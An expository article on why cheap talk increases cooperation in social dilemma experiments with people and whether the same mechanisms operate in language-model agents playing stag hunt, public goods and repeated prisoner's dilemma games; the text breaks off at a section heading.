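# Why talking helps cooperation, and whether the mechanisms carry over to language models

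## Social dilemmas, cheap talk and how much talking helps people

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. Pollution and cheating on income tax are examples. *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma* (Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski, 1976) gives the example of soldiers in a large battle. Each soldier is safest taking no risks, since one soldier hardly affects the outcome. But if all of them reason this way, the army breaks and they end up worse off than if all had been willing to fight.

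Psychologists and economists study such situations in the laboratory, usually with small sums of money at stake, and they have known since the late 1950s that conversation affects cooperation. People who can talk before they choose cooperate far more than people who cannot, even when the talk is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and change no payoff. Researchers still disagree about why. They now also disagree about whether whatever makes talk work between people is present in programs built on language models, which also deal with one another by exchanging messages.

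### Three games

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. To cooperate is to choose what is best for the pair; to defect is to choose what is best for oneself given what the other does. Here are the points one player earns in a typical version:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
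|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 37 | 17 |

The other player faces the same payoffs. Two cooperators get 30 each and two defectors get 17 each, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, with 37 instead of 30 if the other cooperates and 17 instead of 0 if the other defects.

A public goods game creates the same conflict in a larger group. In *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024) had villagers in northern Namibia play one in groups of four. Each player held 10 coins and decided how many to put into a group account. The experimenters doubled the account's total and split it equally among the four, including anyone who had put in nothing. Each contributed coin became two coins for the group but returned only half a coin to the person who gave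 it. Each player finished with 20 coins if all four gave everything and 10 if nobody gave. A player who kept all 10 while the other three gave everything finished with 25.

The stag hunt resembles these games, except that a player's best choice depends on what the other player does, and this matters a great deal for talk. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Say that the stag is worth 30 points to each of them, a hare 17, and waiting for a stag alone 0. Each hunter then does best by making the same choice as the other. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are therefore equilibria, sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Game theorists call a game with several equilibria a coordination game, and the players' difficulty is to arrive at the same one.

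### Why cheap talk should change nothing

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose you believe the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating earns you 30*p* points on average, and defecting earns you 37*p* + 17(1 − *p*), or 17 + 20*p*. Defecting therefore earns you 17 − 10*p* more points than cooperating, which is 17 if you are certain the other player will defect and 7 if you are certain they will cooperate. A conversation can change *p*, but defecting earns you more at every value of *p*.

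You also have little reason to believe what your partner says. A player who intends to cooperate wants a partner who cooperates, because the player then earns 30 points instead of 0. A player who intends to defect wants the same kind of partner, because the player then earns 37 instead of 17. Both gain by saying they will cooperate, so the announcement doesn't help you tell them apart. The standard conclusion is that in a one-shot game, which the partners play only once, players will defect whatever they say. The argument is weaker for a repeated game, in which the same partners meet again and again, because a player who defects now may do worse later. One-shot experiments are therefore the harder test of whether talk helps.

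In the stag hunt, by contrast, hunting the stag is your better choice once you think the chance that your partner will hunt it too is above 17/30, or about 57%. A message that raises your confidence from 40% to 80% therefore changes your best choice, even if neither of you is generous or honest by nature.

All of this assumes that the players care only about the points. For someone whose dislike of defecting on a cooperative partner outweighs the 7 points they would gain, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. If they dislike defecting only in that case, defection remains the best reply to defection, and two such people face a game much more like a stag hunt than the one in the table. So when talk raises cooperation in an experiment, it is evidence that the payoffs leave out something people care about, not that the arithmetic is wrong. The competing explanations differ on what that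 something is and whether talking creates it or merely lets people act on it.

### How large the effect is

David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis pooled 130 experiments from 37 studies. The mean cooperation rate was 47.4%, compared with a theoretical rate of zero for a one-shot game. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) puts the average gain in cooperation from a chance to meet and talk at 40 percentage points, citing Sally and later work by the psychologist Daniel Balliet.

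In their own experiment, run in Amsterdam, pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player got 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other got nothing. Of the players who met only after choosing, 21% cooperated, compared with 77% of those who first talked freely for two minutes.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 effect sizes and found that communication increased cooperation by an average of *d* = 1.01. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average. This lets researchers compare a study that counts coins with one that counts yes-or-no choices. As a rough guide, if cooperation follows a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means that the average person who talked cooperated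 more than about 84% of those who did not. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

Balliet found a much larger effect for face-to-face discussion (*d* = 1.21) than for written messages (*d* = 0.46). By the same rough guide, the average person would cooperate more than 89% of the silent group after talking face to face, and more than 68% after exchanging written messages. Talk also helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones. In repeated dilemmas, whether people talked before the first round or during play made no reliable difference.

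A much larger analysis has since found a smaller effect. In *Institutions and cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) analyzed six decades of experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Of the features they examined, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what people do) were most strongly associated with cooperation. In experiments that varied one feature at a time, communication had an effect of *d* = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59), based on 191 effect sizes from 76 studies, compared with 0.60 for punishment and 0.46 for reward (*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*).

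It is not obvious why the figure has fallen by more than half since 2010. One guess is that the newer pool includes more experiments in which people typed to each other through computers, as its average equals Balliet's figure for written messages. The effect varies widely between experiments. The prediction interval, the range in which we would expect the effect in a new study to fall, runs from −0.69 to 1.62. There is little doubt that talk helps on average, but in a particular experiment it may have no effect or even reduce cooperation.

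The effect of talk depended partly on how sharply a game set the players' interests against each other. Jin and colleagues measured this conflict with an index, *K*. In a prisoner's dilemma, *K* is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the best and the worst payoff. For the table above that is (30 − 17)/(37 − 0), or 0.35, and a lower value means a harsher conflict. Talk had more effect in the harsher games. By their estimate, a game with a *K* half a point lower would have a *d* about half a point higher. The same tendency appeared when they compared cooperation rates across studies, although it was no longer statistically significant once they kept only the studies with real human partners. If it holds up, it is evidence against the view that talk matters only where interests nearly coincide.

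In the comparison across studies, cooperation was also higher when messages went both ways than when they went only one way. One-way messages were not clearly better than no messages.

### Does talk only help people understand the game?

The simplest explanation is that talking clears up confusion. People in these experiments may not fully understand the game until someone points out that everyone gains if everyone cooperates.

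The usual starting point is a 1977 experiment by Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee. Their groups typically had eight members. Each member could cooperate by taking $2.50, at no cost to anyone, or take $12 and have the experimenters fine all eight members, the taker included, $1.50 each. Taking the $12 left a person $8 better off than cooperating ($12.00 − $1.50 − $2.50). If all eight took it, each was fined a total of $12 and left with nothing.

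In an experiment that Dawes and colleagues reported in 1976, some groups could not talk, some talked about something irrelevant, and others discussed the dilemma itself. Hoenow and Pourviseh describe the irrelevant task as estimating what proportion of an American state's population fell at each income level. About 25% of people cooperated without communication and about 75% with it, but the irrelevant conversation had no effect. The researchers also expected commitment to matter, so they required each member of some groups to make a non-binding announcement of what they intended to do. Those groups cooperated no more than groups that discussed the problem and were forbidden to commit themselves.

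This result rules out the idea that any friendly contact is enough to increase cooperation, at least in that laboratory. It does not rule out the theory that talking helps because people come to understand the game better. That theory predicts the same result, since people may learn a lot about the game by discussing it but learn nothing about it by discussing income levels in an American state.

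A follow-up didn't settle the question either. Dawes and colleagues kept people silent and had the experimenter read them a long sermon on group welfare and private gain, using whales as the illustration. In these groups, 37% of people defected, compared with 76% in groups that heard only the rules. But the sermon also spelled out the consequences of each choice, and the researchers conceded that it might have appealed to people's consciences or simply made them more aware of what they were doing.

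The trouble with the theory is that better understanding of the public goods game could as easily lower cooperation as raise it. A player who understands the game will notice that universal cooperation is best for the group, but also that keeping their own coins pays them more, whatever the others do.

Hoenow and Pourviseh tested this with 216 villagers. One third played without talking, one third talked in their groups about farming before they had heard of the game, and one third discussed the game after the researchers had explained it. Each person then answered two questions about the rules. Talking about the game improved understanding, with 90% getting both questions right, against 74% of those who had not talked and 76% of those who had talked about farming. It also raised contributions from 3.31 coins out of ten without talk to 5.46. But better understanding cannot explain the rise,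 because in all three conditions the people who got a question wrong contributed more than those who got both right. The pattern across the conditions was also the same among only those who had understood the rules.

Part of this evidence rests on small numbers, since only seven of the 72 people who discussed the game failed a question, and nobody assigned people at random to be confused. Other findings point the same way, though. He and colleagues included a condition in which pairs could talk freely for two minutes, except that neither person could say anything that one of the two choices would turn into a lie. They could therefore explain the payoffs to each other but could not promise to cooperate. Cooperation was 43%, compared with 21% without a prior meeting and 77% with unrestricted talk. If talk helped only by explaining the game, the ban on promises should have lowered cooperation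 only slightly. *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas* (Pavitt, 2018) reports on discussions in groups that harvested from a shared and slowly renewing pool. Groups that spent more of their discussion on information about the game kept the pool in worse shape and earned less over time. That is a correlation, and confused groups may simply have needed more explaining, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that talk helps by explaining the game.

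Talking does improve people's understanding, but that is probably a minor cause of cooperation. The Namibian experiment also reopens the question of whether talk unrelated to the dilemma can raise cooperation, which the 1977 result seemed to settle. Talking about farming raised contributions to 4.14 coins. This increase was too small to be statistically reliable in a simple comparison, but it was clearer once the researchers accounted for how close the group members already were. The conversation mainly helped people with few friends or relatives in their group. One difference from 1977 is that the villagers chatted before they knew a game was coming, whereas the earlier groups knew about the dilemma and had to avoid the subject, which may have made their conversation odd.

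### What else talk might do

Four explanations are more plausible. Talking may let people agree on a joint strategy, so that those who are willing to cooperate if others do can count on one another. It may lead people to make promises, which many prefer to keep even though nothing enforces them. It may remind people of a social norm, a rule they prefer to follow if they believe that others follow it and think people should. And it may create a group identity, so that people give weight to the group's interests because they see themselves as members.

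The explanations are compatible, and one sentence in a real conversation ("we're all putting in ten, right?") could work in all of these ways. But they make different predictions when an experimenter controls what people talk about. If promises raise cooperation, banning them should lower it, as it did in Amsterdam. If group identity raises cooperation, the farming talk should help, as it did somewhat in Namibia. He and colleagues attribute most of the gain in their own experiment to people judging, face to face, whether their partner was likely to cooperate. That judgement is useful only to someone who already wants to cooperate with a cooperator, and it doesn't explain why people want to.

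### What a message is to a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. An LLM agent is an LLM working toward a goal. It reads messages and results as text, chooses actions, and writes them out as text for ordinary software to carry out.

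In a prisoner's dilemma between two language-model agents, the experimenter writes a description of the rules and payoffs, and perhaps of what the agent should aim for. If the agents may talk, the software adds one agent's message to the text the other reads before acting. The second agent then generates its choice as a continuation of all that text. The message doesn't change the payoffs, so if the agent only maximised its points, talk would be useless for the same reason it is between people who do the same.

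Added text can still change what a model does, often a good deal, and sometimes for reasons that have no counterpart in the human experiments. The training text contains many examples of people agreeing to things and then doing them, so a model may cooperate after an agreement because that is how such exchanges usually continue. We cannot tell from a cooperation rate whether the model is keeping a promise or only appears to be. A person also remembers a promise they made a minute ago, whereas an agent's earlier promise can affect its later choice only if the software keeps the promise, or some record of it, in the text that the model reads.

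Language models that exchange only text should be compared with people who wrote to each other, for whom Balliet found less than half the effect of meeting in person. The explanation that talking helps players understand the game did poorly for people, but it has to be tested again for models. A model can misread a payoff table, and a partner's message that states the payoffs plainly may correct the mistake, so in some models a better understanding of the payoffs could account for the whole rise in cooperation after talk.

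## Talking as a way to settle on a joint strategy

Economists usually start with how talking changes players' expectations. A player who hears "let's both cooperate" may revise their estimate of what the other player will do, and the new estimate can change which choice is better for them. This explanation doesn't require either player to be honest or kind.

Talk works this way only if cooperation is already an equilibrium. Many games have a good equilibrium and a bad one, and on this account talk helps players reach the good one. Economists call the question of which one they reach "equilibrium selection". In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter had to be at least 57% sure that the other would hunt stag. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no level of confidence is enough, because defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. A repeated prisoner's dilemma does have a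 threshold, and it can be low enough for a short conversation to make the difference.

### How repetition gives players something to agree on

Suppose you play the same prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, and after every round there is an 80% chance of another round with the same partner. A match then lasts five rounds on average. Your partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting for good. If you always cooperate, you can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. If you always defect, you get 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, of which there are four on average, so you can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points.

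The comparison depends on the chance of another round, which economists write as δ. Against grim trigger, cooperating earns 30/(1 − δ) and defecting earns 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating earns at least as much when 30 ≥ 37 − 20δ, or δ ≥ 7/20. Both players using grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 35%. Both defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however long the match, because neither player gains by cooperating alone.

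So even when cooperation can last, you have to guess whether your partner will try it. Say that the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, and that you choose between the same two strategies. These are your average totals:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **You always defect** | 105 | 85 |

Trying cooperation gains you 45 points if the partner plays grim trigger and loses you 17 if the partner always defects. If *p* is the chance that the partner plays grim trigger, trying cooperation raises your expected score when 45*p* is more than 17(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 17/62, about 27%. The table has the structure of a stag hunt, so the repeated dilemma has become a coordination game.

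The threshold depends heavily on the chance of another round. It is about 13% if that chance is 90%, and about 74% if it is 50%. It also depends on the payoff for cooperating alone, which plays no part in the 7/20 condition. If a lone cooperator got 10 points instead of 0, you would risk only 7 points by trying cooperation, and 13% confidence would be enough. In a 2018 survey of repeated-game experiments, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that cooperation without talk tends to be rarer when this threshold is higher.

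Doubts about other players also grow with their number. If one defector is enough to ruin cooperation in a group of four, then to be 27% sure that all three others are willing to cooperate, you have to think each of them is about 65% likely to be willing. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, varied group size without changing the point at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Larger groups cooperated less, which the paper attributes to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. Balliet found that talk helps more in larger groups, perhaps because there is more doubt to remove.

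### When a message is worth believing

Suppose you think that only 20% of potential partners play grim trigger and the rest always defect, so you would do better to defect. Your partner then writes, "I'll cooperate as long as you do." If everyone who plays grim trigger would write this, and half of those who always defect would too, then out of 100 partners, 20 would write it and mean it, and 40 would write it without meaning it. The chance that your partner means it is now one in three, which is above the 27% threshold, so you would do better to try cooperating.

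If every defector wrote the same sentence as the cooperators, you would get it from all 100 partners and learn nothing. With these numbers, the message changes your best choice only if fewer than about two thirds of defectors send it. Players can also ignore each other's messages, and then nobody has a reason to choose their words carefully. So we can't conclude from theory alone that cheap talk will work, only that it might.

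*Cheap Talk* (Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, 1996) proposes two tests of whether a message is believable. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. An offer to cooperate in the repeated dilemma is self-committing, because if you believe your partner and try cooperation, the partner earns 150 points by keeping the offer and 105 by breaking it. But the offer is not self-signalling, because a partner who intends to defect throughout also has a reason to make it, earning 105 points if you believe it and 85 if you don't.

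Robert Aumann had raised this objection in 1990. In some versions of the stag hunt, a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunter is away chasing the stag. A player will then say "stag" whichever animal they have decided to hunt, so the listener learns nothing from the word.

The objection assumes that people decide what to do before they speak. If two hunters decide only after talking, and both have said "stag" and expect each other to act on it, each does best by hunting stag. The objection would also be weaker if people disliked lying, because fewer defectors would make false offers. How informative a message is therefore depends on how many people who plan to defect say they will cooperate, and experimenters can count them.

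### Buttons, pledges and free conversation

*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011) did so with 180 people at Purdue University. Groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs that changed at random every round, and after each round there was a 95% chance of another. Players could see how many choices in their group had been cooperative but not who had made them, so nobody could build a reputation. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, because one defection could set off defection by the whole group.

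In one version, each player pressed a button before every round to announce cooperation, defection or "not sure". Players cooperated 64% of the time after announcing cooperation, 45% after "not sure" and 7% after announcing defection. They also cooperated more when more of the others announced cooperation. Yet overall cooperation was not reliably higher than in groups that could not send messages. Of the players who had the chance, 42% defected at least once after everyone, themselves included, had announced cooperation. And when the other players did not announce cooperation, people cooperated less than in the groups without messages.

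Camera and colleagues also tried making announcements binding. Any player could pay 1 point for an audit, which took 10 points from everyone whose choice contradicted their latest announcement. Under this rule, people who announced cooperation cooperated 89% of the time, but only 32% of announcements were for cooperation, compared with 61% when they were not binding. Overall cooperation was no higher than without announcements, and by some measures it was lower. *Binding promises and cooperation among strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013) also reports that binding promises did not increase cooperation.

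The binding message committed players to cooperate whatever their partners did, which left them open to exploitation even though a binding message ought to be the most believable kind. A player who stayed "not sure" could take advantage of one who had pledged, and could even pay for the audit that enforced the pledge. Players who had announced "not sure" and then defected requested 46% of the audits. Cooperation in the repeated game depends on a conditional plan to cooperate as long as the others do, and players had no button for announcing such a plan.

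Free conversation was far more effective. When groups could chat for two minutes every four rounds, everybody cooperated in the first round of every match, and average cooperation was more than 30 percentage points above every other version. All the groups discussed a plan for cooperating, but only 40% discussed what to do about a defector, so people don't seem to need an explicit threat to agree. This part of the experiment consisted of one session with 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The contrast is probably real, though, because David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn also found that free messages raised cooperation and fixed ones did not, in a game where two sellers set prices.

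Equilibrium selection doesn't fully explain the contrast. Conversation lets people reply to each other and revise their plans, but when Camera and colleagues let players revise their button announcements three times, the results were no better than with no communication. Typing a sentence has no more effect on a player's payoff than pressing a button, and a player determined to defect can do either. If people believe the sentence more, or feel more bound by it, the reason is probably something other than the payoffs.

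### When one conversation is enough

If talking helps because it lets players settle on a plan, one conversation at the start should provide most of the benefit. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested this in a repeated dilemma with the same payoffs as in the calculation above and the same 80% chance of another round. Pairs could chat before every round, only before the first, or not at all. The computer misreported 10% of choices, and players' points depended on their partner's reported choice. These errors make cooperation riskier and raise the confidence a player needs from 27% to 40%.

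In one version of Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, players could see what their partners had actually chosen. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, calculated from the data that players in this version cooperated 26% of the time without chat, 79% with a chat before the first round and 90% with a chat before every round. Most of the gain therefore came from the first conversation, as the theory predicts.

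When players could see only the reported choices and talked just once, cooperation started high and then fell, because a player who saw a defection could not tell whether the partner had cheated or the computer had made an error. Chatting before every round kept cooperation high. In an earlier draft, Dvorak and Fehrler say that people used these later chats to share information and coordinate, and that many truthfully reported what they had seen. People who could talk also forgave defections more readily.

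In theory, those later chats could have weakened cooperation. After a defection, both players would earn more by returning to cooperation at once than by punishing each other for several rounds. If they can talk, they may agree to do that, and a player who foresees this has less to fear from defecting. Dvorak and Fehrler show that a different punishment avoids the problem. The player who defected cooperates for one round while the partner defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The partner earns more in that round than by forgiving straight away, and so has no reason to waive the punishment. In practice, the prospect of easy forgiveness doesn't seem to weaken cooperation much, since Camera and colleagues found that the chance to talk again later did not significantly reduce cooperation at the start.

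Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes that talking makes players more confident in each other but never certain. If so, people who have talked should still care how much they would lose by cooperating alone, and the experiments support this. In two versions of the game with different payoffs to a lone cooperator, chat before play raised cooperation by 48 and 57 percentage points.

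### Language models in a stag hunt

The same mechanism could operate between LLM agents if one agent's message changes what another predicts, and that prediction changes what the other agent does. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four 2024 models from different developers (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a stag hunt. Each agent got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3 points each. An agent therefore scores better on average by hunting the stag if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be more than about 67% likely to do so.

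Without messages, no agent hunted the stag. When each agent could broadcast one word before choosing, the cooperation rate was 96.7%. In the cooperative rounds, 73% of the words were "stag". Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because neither word names an action.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups of two pairs, with both models in each pair from the same family. These groups cooperated 52% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. Similar models may make similar choices even without messages, which would make messages less necessary for coordination.

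The jump from 0% to 96.7% came in an easy test. A hare hunter got 3 points whatever the others did, so an agent that planned to hunt hares had nothing to gain by saying "stag", and Aumann's objection has little force in such a game. The prompts may also have contributed to the increase. The prompt for the message stage told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others, and the next prompt asked whether the words they had seen signalled an intent to cooperate. Agents in the silent version got neither hint. Keeping the hints but scrambling the words would show how much of the increase came from the hints.

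Talking had worse results in Madmoun and Lahlou's other game, which is harder. Four agents played a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to the agent that gave it. After seeing the contributions, an agent could spend a token to take 3 tokens away from another. With one-word messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of what the agents had, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5.

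Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation. Exploitation can't be the cause, because it only moves tokens between agents and leaves the average unchanged. Higher contributions should have raised the average, since each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. That leaves punishment, which destroys four tokens for every one an agent spends on it, and so can lower welfare even when cooperation rises. One possibility is that the messages created expectations and the agents then punished those who fell short of them.

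The rise in contributions is not a clear case of equilibrium selection either. The agents knew the game had a fixed number of rounds. An agent interested only in its own tokens would contribute nothing in the last round and would not spend tokens to punish anyone. The other agents could foresee this, so they would have no reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

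When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier to 4, messages increased contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose as well. With four players, though, a multiplier of 4 returns to each player exactly one token for each token they give. The agents lost nothing by contributing, so the game was no longer a social dilemma. The same was true of a further test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, in which cooperation rose from 0% to 100%. These results are good evidence that models can use words to coordinate, but much weaker evidence about whether talk can overcome a conflict of interest.

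### People who talk to a model

Anwar and Georgalos ran the repeated dilemma with 234 people at two British universities in 2026. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. The payoffs and the 80% chance of another round were the same as in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, but the computer made no errors. Each person played seven matches, with a fresh copy of the model in each.

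People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they could chat before the first round and 85% when they could chat before every round. The change came from the people. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round, with or without chat, whereas people did so 58% of the time without chat and 92% of the time after a single chat.

People without chat seem not to have known how cooperative the model would be. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, copying its partner's previous choice, so defecting on it cost them money. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 105 points on average, while cooperating earns 150. Yet always defecting best described the play of about 40% of the people who could not chat. They seem to have learned from experience, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three matches to 52% in the last three.

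But Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask people what they expected, and expectations may be only part of the explanation. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that, in one-shot games without conversation, people expected an AI to cooperate as often as a person would, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. Chatting with GPT-5.2 may have made people more reluctant to exploit it as well as more confident that it would cooperate.

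The students who played GPT-5.2 without chat were also from a different university (in Birmingham) than those who chatted with it (in Lancaster). The difference in location is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap, because other Birmingham students, who chatted with a human partner before every round, cooperated 76% of the time. That is somewhat less than the 85% for people who chatted as often with the model, but this difference nearly disappeared in the last three matches.

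In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, chatting before every round added less than one percentage point to the effect of a single chat, compared with 11 points in Dvorak and Fehrler's data. They suggest that GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first that later conversations had little to repair. When cooperation broke down in the version with chat before every round, the person had defected first in 95% of cases. Their game also had no computer errors, which could explain the difference equally well, since errors also give partners something to repair. Telling the two explanations apart would require pairs of people who chat only once in the error-free game, which the experiment did not include.

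They also estimated which simple strategies best described people's choices. After a single chat with the model, the most common was grim trigger, at 56%. With chat before every round, it was unconditional cooperation, at 40%. When people chatted before every round with another person instead, the estimates were 40% for tit-for-tat and only 15% for unconditional cooperation. These differences are weak evidence that people trust a machine more than they trust each other, because the three strategies lead to the same choices until somebody defects. Only about 16% of the rounds that people played with GPT-5.2 after chatting came after a defection, so the estimates for those people rest on a small share of their rounds.

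Finally, Anwar and Georgalos compared what speakers said with what they did. When a speaker had offered to cooperate if their partner did, and the partner cooperated, the speaker kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases. When a speaker had threatened to punish a defection, and the partner defected, the speaker carried out the threat in only 50% of 108 cases. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people keep their promises but often bluff when they threaten.

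But their figures pool both sides of the conversation, and GPT-5.2 did most of this kind of talking. Their percentages for the version with chat before every round imply that people made only about 14 of roughly 560 threats and about 10 of 520 conditional offers. The contrast therefore mainly reflects the model's behavior. The model may have forgiven people's defections because they could talk again afterward, and theorists feared that this sort of forgiveness would undermine threats. If so, the forgiveness did little damage here.

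### Cooperation that expectations cannot explain

Talking also increases cooperation in dilemmas that people play only once, as it did for the pairs in Amsterdam. Settling on a joint strategy doesn't explain this, because a one-shot dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium for players who care only about points.

Talking also changes expectations in those games. In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* (Bruttel and Petrishcheva, 2024), 144 people played a one-shot dilemma without talking and then another, with a new partner, after a five-minute chat. Cooperation rose from 44% to 64%. The share who thought their partner was more likely to cooperate than to defect was 56% in the silent game, 76% once people knew they would be able to chat, and 86% after the chat. People's certainty about their guesses rose from 77 out of 100 before the chat to 89 after it. They were too hopeful,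 on average putting the chance that their partner had cooperated at 79%, compared with the actual rate of 64%.

Among players who expected their partner to cooperate after the chat, the surest were the most likely to cooperate themselves. In the silent game, how sure such players were made no reliable difference to whether they cooperated. The new optimism after the chat would have given someone who cared only about points more reason to defect, because defecting gained a player 10 points if the partner defected too and 30 if the partner cooperated. Bruttel and Petrishcheva suggest that talking makes people care more about what the partner earns. The evidence for this is weak, because everyone played the silent game first and the analysis doesn't test whether the two patterns differ.

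In the Amsterdam experiment, He and colleagues estimated that about 74% of the effect comes from judging the partner. This estimate also leaves open why people don't take advantage of a partner they expect to cooperate. One possible reason is that they have just promised not to.

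## Why people keep promises that nothing enforces

A promise is a statement to someone else that one will do something. Nothing enforces promises in a one-shot dilemma, yet cooperation fell sharply when He and colleagues banned them in their Amsterdam experiment. People seem to give their own promises some weight and expect others to do the same.

### Forecasts, threats and contracts

A promise differs from a forecast because breaking it gives the listener grounds for complaint. Someone who says "I'll put in ten coins, you can count on it" and then puts in two has broken a promise, while someone who said "I'll probably put in ten" has only guessed wrong. The word "promise" seems to matter little. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one, 54% of those who promised to stamp a postcard and mail it back within a week did so, as did 52%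 of those whose commitment left the word out. Researchers who classify messages usually count any plain statement of intent as a promise.

A threat also announces an action, but one the listener doesn't want, so the listener has no reason to complain if the speaker backs down. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) compared promises and threats among students in Stockholm. A seller could invest 60 kronor to create 100 kronor, and a buyer then proposed how to split the 100. If the seller rejected the split, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost the 60 kronor. Ten sellers invested after the buyer promised a particular split, and all ten buyers kept their promise. Nine sellers threatened to reject low offers. Five of their buyers made low offers anyway, and only one of those five sellers rejected the offer.

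The numbers are small, but they show the same contrast in people that Anwar and Georgalos found in data produced mostly by GPT-5.2. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain it by fairness. A buyer who hands over a promised 80 kronor leaves each side 20 kronor better off, so keeping the promise is both honest and fair. A seller who carries out a threat to reject 50 kronor loses that money without making the result more equal, because the buyer ends up 60 kronor ahead of the seller either way.

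An enforceable contract lets an outside party, such as a court, penalise whoever breaks it. *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) lists three reasons for honouring an obligation: outside enforcement, concern for reputation and the moral force of the promise. To study moral force separately from reputation, experimenters use anonymous partners who never meet again.

### Promises or concern for the group?

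Discussing a dilemma may lead group members to make promises, but it may also make them care more about one another. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, separated these effects by varying how much good a cooperative act did.

Suppose cooperating costs you $2 and brings the rest of your group $10. You will cooperate if you value a dollar for them at more than 20 cents of your own. If your $2 brings them only $3, you have to value their dollar at more than 67 cents. A discussion that raises that value from 10 cents to 40 changes your choice in the first case but not in the second. So if talk works by making people care about the group's welfare, it should help more when cooperation brings the group more. The force of a promise doesn't depend on how much the group gains. If breaking your word would bother you as much as losing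 $3, you will pay the $2 in both cases.

In Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's experiment with 441 female undergraduates, discussion raised cooperation, and the size of the effect did not depend on how useful cooperation was. Other analyses gave more direct evidence that group members made commitments to cooperate and honoured them.

This finding counts against one version of the group-identity explanation, in which members cooperate because of the good it does. It counts less against a version in which they cooperate out of loyalty, because a loyal member might contribute even when it achieves little. The finding is also a failure to detect a difference, which is weaker evidence than detecting one. And it is hard to reconcile with the 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, in which groups cooperated just as much when forbidden to commit themselves. Perhaps people in a free discussion can make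 their intentions clear without announcing them. The Amsterdam ban was stricter, since it covered anything that might turn out to be a lie.

Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, asked people for pledges rather than letting them volunteer promises. Their two experiments compared several kinds of pledge with no pledge. Pledging raised cooperation, but the effect depended on how much commitment the pledge required. Chen and Komorita describe a two-stage dilemma in which group members decide what to pledge and then what to do. They argue that pledges help members form expectations of each other only if pledging commits a person to something.

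Requiring commitment can also put people off, as binding announcements did in Camera and colleagues' experiment at Purdue. Promises in free conversation seem to avoid this problem, since people make them readily and mostly keep them. This may be partly because speakers choose their own words. Ederer and Stremitzer note that promises had only small effects in a later experiment where the experimenters wrote them in advance.

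### When nobody can see the promise broken

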